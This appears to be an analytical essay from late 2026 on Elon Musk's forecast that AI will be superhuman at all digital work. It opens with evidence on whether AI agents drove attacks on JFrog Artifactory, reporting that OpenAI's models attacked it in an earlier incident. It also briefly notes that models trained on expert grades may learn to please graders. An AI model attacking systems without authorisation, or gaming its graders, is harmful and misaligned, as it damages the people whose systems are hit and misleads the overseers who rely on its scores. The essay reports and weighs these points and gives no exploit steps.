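OpenAI and JFrog have both confirmed that OpenAI's models attacked Artifactory in the incident that reached Hugging Face. CVE-2026-66384, the flaw that CISA added to its catalogue on 27 August, appears to come from that incident, since its entry in the US vulnerability database refers to OpenAI's technical report.

There is no comparable evidence about the people who attacked Artifactory in August and September. Techzine's *Software targeted in Hugging Face attack exploited again* said it was unclear whether humans or automated agents were responsible. Good evidence would be an AI company's records of an attacker's requests, or an agent's instructions left on a machine the attacker had used. OpenAI had such records in July because the models were its own. Fastly's analysis and the published accounts of watchTowr's and Wiz's findings include neither kind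 of evidence.

Wiz calls attacks AI-driven when it thinks they are, as in *Loud, Fast, and Everywhere*, which describes such attacks on cloud and software-building systems. Its two-sentence summary of the Artifactory attacks doesn't mention AI. This is slight evidence against AI involvement, but a summary that short leaves out a lot.

John Watters, chief executive of the security company iCounter, discussed the August flaw with SC Media. He called the earlier case, in which a model had exploited Artifactory by itself, a preview of threats to come. He offered no evidence that AI had played a part in the new attacks.

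The remaining argument, based on the speed of the attacks, is weak. A fix shows skilled readers where the mistake was, and people were turning patches into attacks within days, or even hours, long before AI agents existed. In October 2014 the developers of Drupal, a system for running websites, fixed a severe flaw and later warned owners to assume that attackers had compromised any site not updated within seven hours. In May 2022, about seven months before ChatGPT's release, the network equipment maker F5 disclosed an authentication bypass in its BIG-IP products that also scored 9.8, and attackers were using it within a week. Three days is unremarkable for a flaw this severe, and Fastly itself described the course of the attacks as "a standard weaponization pattern".

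After 1 September, attackers hardly needed AI because they could copy the public exploit. CISA classes the flaw as "automatable" in MITRE's CVE record, which means an ordinary program can attack many targets without a person handling each one. This kind of mass scanning is decades old and requires no AI model.

AI would have been most useful before then, to anyone working out an attack without the public exploit. The intruders at OpenInfra Europe evidently managed this by 31 August, as did the security companies testing that day. Either group could have had an agent compare the old and new versions of Artifactory, which agents do well, but a competent human team could also have done it over a weekend.

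The attacks that combined two older flaws may have a more specific link to AI, because the chain that Codex found in four hours probably relied on the same pair. PentesterLab's roundup of 17 August drew attention to an article about the chain. Wiz saw the first attacks on 15 August, so the attackers could have read the article only if it was already out by then. If they did copy the chain, they benefited from an AI model's work, though they may not have used one themselves. MITRE's record of CVE-2026-42016 also credits an OpenAI researcher, but only for discovering the flaw.

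Coding agents were so widely used by the summer of 2026 that at least one of these attackers probably used one, perhaps to write a scanner or part of the backdoor. This is a guess based on how common the tools were, and it would apply equally to almost any attack that year.

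## Musk's forecast of superhuman AI at all digital tasks

Musk's forecast covers far more than hacking, so the Artifactory flaw and the attacks on it are weak evidence for or against it. General measures of AI progress are better evidence, and by December 2026 they supported the forecast considerably, though most of that support came from fields where a computer can check the answer.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reproduced Musk's post in full in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026). Musk's post had 1.54 million views by then, more than four times as many as Rauch's.

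### What would make the forecast true

Musk forecast what AI "will be able to do", not its economic effects. He would still be right if AI could do an accountant's whole job but firms kept their accountants. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *马斯克：明年底AI通吃数字领域工作* (2026), reported that he told a G20 meeting on 1 September that AI would completely replace people in digital jobs by the end of 2027. That is a bigger claim, because replacing people also depends on cost, law and trust.

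Digital tasks include writing software, contracts, tax returns and film scripts, but not surgery or plumbing. Taken literally, the term also covers most of what a manager does by email and video call.

"Superhuman" could mean better than a typical worker or better than anyone alive. At the same G20 meeting, according to IANS's *Musk warns G20 of looming AI power crunch* (2026), Musk predicted that at some point in 2027 AI would write software at the level of Stockfish, a chess program that beats the strongest players. He said it would then be "impossible for a human to compete". If he applies that standard to all digital work, AI would also have to beat the best lawyers and novelists. The gap between typical and top performance can be wide. Chess programs were beating ordinary club players by the late 1970s, but none beat a reigning world champion in a match until 1997.

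It also matters whether "anything" means every task or merely most of them.

| | AI beats the average worker | AI beats the best expert |
|---|---|---|
| At most digital tasks | Plausible by the end of 2027 | Possible, if the fastest trends continue and spread to work that is hard to check |
| At every digital task | Unlikely, because one stubborn exception is enough to refute it | Very unlikely, though closest to what Musk wrote |

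The word "every" makes the forecast much harder to meet. Suppose that digital work consists of 100 kinds of task, and that AI has a 99% chance of being superhuman at each of them by the deadline. If those chances were independent, the chance of its being superhuman at all 100 would be

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

With a 95% chance for each task, the chance of all of them together falls to 0.6%. The true figures would be higher, because a better model usually improves at many tasks together. But Musk would be wrong if people still did even one kind of task better, while an agent searching for flaws needs only one success in a thousand attempts.

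Estimates for single tasks can be far below 95%. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher tried AI on parts of his own work. He asked Claude Code to rebuild a web interface for a complex economic model, and the result worked but was full of factual errors. He gave AI a 50% chance of getting it right on the first try by late 2027, though newer models may already do better.

### The case for it

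METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. It gives the same tasks, mostly in software, to models and to skilled people, and times the people. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

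About 13.3 months separated that report from the end of 2027, which is enough for 3.7 doublings:

27 hours × 2^3.7 ≈ 350 hours

That is about two months of full-time work. A model that could do that much engineering in one go would change the software industry. But it would still fail half the time on tasks of that length, so even if the trend continued perfectly, the result wouldn't be what Musk described.

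Mathematics provides better evidence for the word "superhuman". In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI (2026) published a proof by its models of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The models found the proof on 18 October and the next day translated it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. The proof also settles two other central conjectures that specialists had worked on for decades. In November, mathematicians working with AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The world's best mathematicians had failed to solve these problems, so AI has met the strictest reading of Musk's standard on them.

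AI may also be speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI contributes to the company's AI research. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own work probably caused most of the increase, and METR observed no bottleneck that would stop the rate from rising further. If that holds, forecasts that only extend past trends would give dates that are too late.

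Outsiders can't check this finding very well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also wrote that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations. The finding deserves weight because METR had unusual access, but a doubling with a range from 1.3 to 3 is consistent with quite different futures.

### How far task lengths predict real work

Statisticians and amateurs have both re-examined METR's method. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling in human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold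 increases. This makes some of the early progress look less impressive. It affects the recent trend less, because today's leading models have horizons far beyond 30 minutes, and difficulty rises more regularly in that range.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, LessWrong contributor ErnestScribbler (2026) tested what happens if METR's estimates of how long tasks take people are wrong. The doubling time of the models' horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation. A consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at METR's rate of doubling, that would move any predicted date by only about four months. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because people fail at long tasks too.

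The larger doubt is whether the tasks resemble ordinary work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to using a chart about software engineering to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of all knowledge workers. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) reports that even inside OpenAI and Google, data on real work show much shorter task lengths than forecasts based on METR's chart. Benchmark-based estimates of the task length that AI completes 80% of the time were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

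A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's pace. If real work stayed 18 months behind the benchmarks, AI at the end of 2027 would handle tasks inside OpenAI about as well as the benchmarks implied it could in mid-2026. Naam thinks the lag is growing, because OpenAI's internal figure rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

Part of the gap may come from what employees ask for. People tend to give a tool the hardest jobs they think it might manage and leave out context a colleague would know. Researchers disagree about how to interpret the gap, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But a forecast about "anything digital" has to cover messy requests with missing context, since these make up much of digital work.

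### Where AI fell short in late 2026

AI models have gaps even in programming. In October, Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, launched a test that grades AI-written code changes on whether the person in charge of a project would accept them (*FrontierCode 2.0*, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026). A good human programmer new to a project would also have some changes rejected, so the score doesn't prove that people do better. But it does show that, 13 months before Musk's deadline, the best public models were well short of Stockfish's dominance in chess.

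Judging research looks harder for AI than doing it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. With only 92 pairs, luck can move a score by about 10 points either way, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026). Two scored near chance and Astra scored below it. The newer models were far better at mathematics than earlier ones, but they showed no sign of being better at judging research proposals.

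METR found something similar when it asked models to design new tests of AI. Its researchers considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports, and models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR described newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish, so better models may not settle the argument quickly.

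Some of the failures are on much easier tasks. Before the US elections of November 2026, a non-profit asked seven chatbots practical questions about voting, and 14% of the answers they gave in October were wrong or outdated. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (NPR, 2026) gives an error rate of one in three for Claude and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, though the non-profit got comparable results on the web interface. A county election clerk would rarely make these mistakes. They probably come more from stale information than from weak reasoning. Better access to official sources could fix many of them within a year, but for now they are mundane exceptions to a forecast that covers "anything".

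### From hacking to other digital work

Musk's forecast followed a conversation about hacking, where an agent can usually test whether its attack worked. Mathematical proofs can also be checked, using Lean. AI made its most striking progress of 2026 in these two fields, but that progress is poor evidence of how well it will do at work that lacks such a test.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. AI companies have deliberately targeted these fields, where they can efficiently train models through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results. Epoch cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way in fields where results can't be checked automatically.

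Software can check only part of legal work. It can confirm that every case cited in a brief exists and that each quotation is accurate, but not that the argument will persuade a judge. The court rules once, months later, and another judge might have ruled differently. An editor who cuts a chapter gets no clear answer about whether the cut improved the book. A manager who reorganises a department may wait two years to see the effect, and will never find out what would have happened otherwise.

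Trying many times doesn't help much either. An agent could write a thousand versions of a brief overnight, but a lawyer can file only one. Picking the best one takes the kind of judgement at which models did little better than chance in the safety research test.

Some of the skill at finding flaws may still transfer to other digital tasks. Most of the models that find flaws are general ones that also draft contracts and summarise reports. Keeping track of a long task and noticing one's own mistakes are useful in any office. Where automatic checks don't exist, companies can train models on experts' grades, although this is slower and more expensive, and a model may learn to please the graders. METR's results on designing tests suggest that models do improve at such work, from a lower starting point.

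An AI's skill at hacking is therefore good evidence that it can do other programming and mathematics, and perhaps the rule-bound parts of tax law that Schneier had in mind. It is weak evidence that the AI can edit or manage well. The August flaw gives no reason to think Musk is right about those fields, though he could be.

### Marcus's reply

Marcus, whose reputation rests partly on years of criticising the AI industry's claims, answered Musk on 2 September. His main complaint was that Musk had made the same prediction in April 2024 with a deadline at the end of 2025, and had now "quietly" moved the date to 2027.

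The comparison is a little unfair to Musk because the claims differ. In 2024 he predicted AI "smarter than any one human", a vague phrase that could describe a system with several glaring weaknesses. The August forecast excludes physical work, but it will be correct only if AI succeeds at every other task.

Marcus had offered both times to bet Musk a million dollars, and Musk never responded. After the first offer, an investor, Damion Hankejh, proposed raising the stake to $10 million, as Marcus recounts in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. Musk's silence isn't very informative about whether he believed his own forecast, because a million dollars means almost nothing to someone that rich.

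A more useful part of the reply concerns ten challenges from a bet Marcus made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. On 2 September he put the number that AI had solved at "approximately zero". Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, set them out:

1. Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes.
2. Answer questions about a new novel reliably.
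3. Write obituaries and short biographies without obvious inventions.
4. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human help.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays on the same terms.
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries on the same terms.
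10. Convert arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check.

AI did the tenth at scale within weeks of Marcus's post. In September Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents had written in 11 days under one researcher (*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, 2026). On 26 October Axiom Math announced that its agents had done the same in 24 days for the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages (*Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, 2026).

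Neither project ran the exact test in the bet. A footnote requires success on 20 papers out of 20, from different areas of mathematics. It also limits the test to proofs that build on results already in computer-checked libraries, which makes the test easier than what the agents did, because they had to build much of the groundwork. The human direction doesn't disqualify the projects, because the tenth challenge, unlike the three before it, doesn't require "little or no human involvement". The bet also allows ten person-weeks of effort for each task, far more than one researcher working for 11 days.

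It is arguable whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would meet the ninth challenge. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but such a proof is surely a discovery of that calibre. The judges would have to decide whether it counts as a scientific discovery and how much people had contributed.

AI has also made progress on the fourth challenge. ARC-AGI-3 tests models on small, unfamiliar games without instructions. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. The leading models had scored under 1% in March. These games are much simpler than "almost any" commercial video game, so the challenge probably remains open.

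A fair count in December 2026 is therefore at least one, and arguably two. Marcus's count of "approximately zero" was out of date soon after he wrote it. It also depends on strict words such as "reliably" and "bug-free", so a model that follows nine new novels perfectly but invents a character in the tenth would still fail.

Brundage wins if AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, the same deadline as Musk's. He stands to win $2,000 or lose $20,000, both for charity, so the bet made financial sense for him only if he put his chances above 91%. Forecasters in Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance in January 2025. They also gave AI a 90% chance of being able to convert arbitrary proofs before 2030, and it could do so more than three years before that date.

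All ten challenges in the bet are digital, so Musk's forecast requires AI to beat people at each of them. If AI succeeded at only eight, Marcus would lose the bet but could still be right about Musk. AI could also match a Pulitzer winner without surpassing every writer alive.

### Musk's record

Musk has predicted for years that AI will surpass people. In 2017 he expected AI to outperform humans at everything between 2030 and 2040, according to *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (Mehta, 2026). *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) covers the first forecast in the table, and PPC Land covers the one he made at the World Economic Forum in Davos.

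| Date and place | Claim | Deadline | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024, interview on X | AI smarter than any one human | Around the end of 2025 | Missed |
| December 2024, post on X | AI increasingly likely to exceed any single human's intelligence | End of 2025 | Missed |
| June 2025, Y Combinator event | Digital superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than any human at anything | 2025, or 2026 for sure | 2025 missed; people still do better at some tasks with weeks of 2026 left |
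| January 2026, Davos | AI smarter than any human | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | First date close and unlikely to be met in full; second open |
| 31 August 2026, reply to Rauch | Anything digital at a superhuman level | End of 2027 | Open |
| 1 September 2026, G20 | Software that no human can compete with; all digital work | During 2027; end of 2027 | Open |
| 23 September 2026, reply to François Chollet on X (date of report) | AI will "beat all fields" | End of 2027, or 2028 at the latest | Open |

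*2025 in AI predictions*, a review of past forecasts, grades Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 as "Mostly false, though jagged capabilities make evaluation difficult". "Jagged" means that a model can be very good at one task and poor at a similar one. The same difficulty will arise at the end of 2027 unless people agree on a test beforehand.

Mehta writes that Musk's timeline keeps shrinking, which was true between 2017 and 2024, when the expected date moved from the 2030s to 2025. Since then the date has slipped, as Marcus complains, from 2025 to 2026, then 2027, and now possibly 2028. Over that time it has stayed between about six months and just over two years away. Musk's date for AI that exceeds all of humanity combined has also slipped, since he put it five years away in both April 2024 and January 2026.

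The September reply both extended and widened the claim. Chollet, an AI researcher, had been writing about the sciences, including chemistry and archaeology, which involve laboratory work and excavation, so "all fields" seems to drop the exception for physical work that Musk had made three weeks earlier.

This record is a good reason to disregard how confident Musk sounds, but it isn't evidence about AI. AI was far more capable in December 2026 than when he first named 2025. And someone who always predicts that something will happen within two years will eventually be right if it ever happens.

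He also profits when people believe him. Morris noted that in April 2024 Musk was trying to persuade investors to put billions into xAI, the company he founded, which makes the Grok models. Morris added that Musk's forecasts about things he is selling are often premature, citing self-driving Teslas and the Cybertruck. Less than a week before the exchange with Rauch, Musk was explaining why his own company had to build powerful AI before others did, according to Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*. Marcus thinks the predictions serve to drive up the price of Musk's shares.

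At the G20, Musk asked governments to let companies introduce new technologies without permission and encouraged countries to build power stations for AI data centres. Both would help his businesses. He also warned that in 2027 AI chips would need at least 15 gigawatts more power than was available, because chip production was growing by 40% to 50% a year and electricity supply outside China by only 10% to 20%. He expects AI to master all digital work that same year. The shortage might not prevent a company from training one superhuman model, but it would limit how many people could use it.
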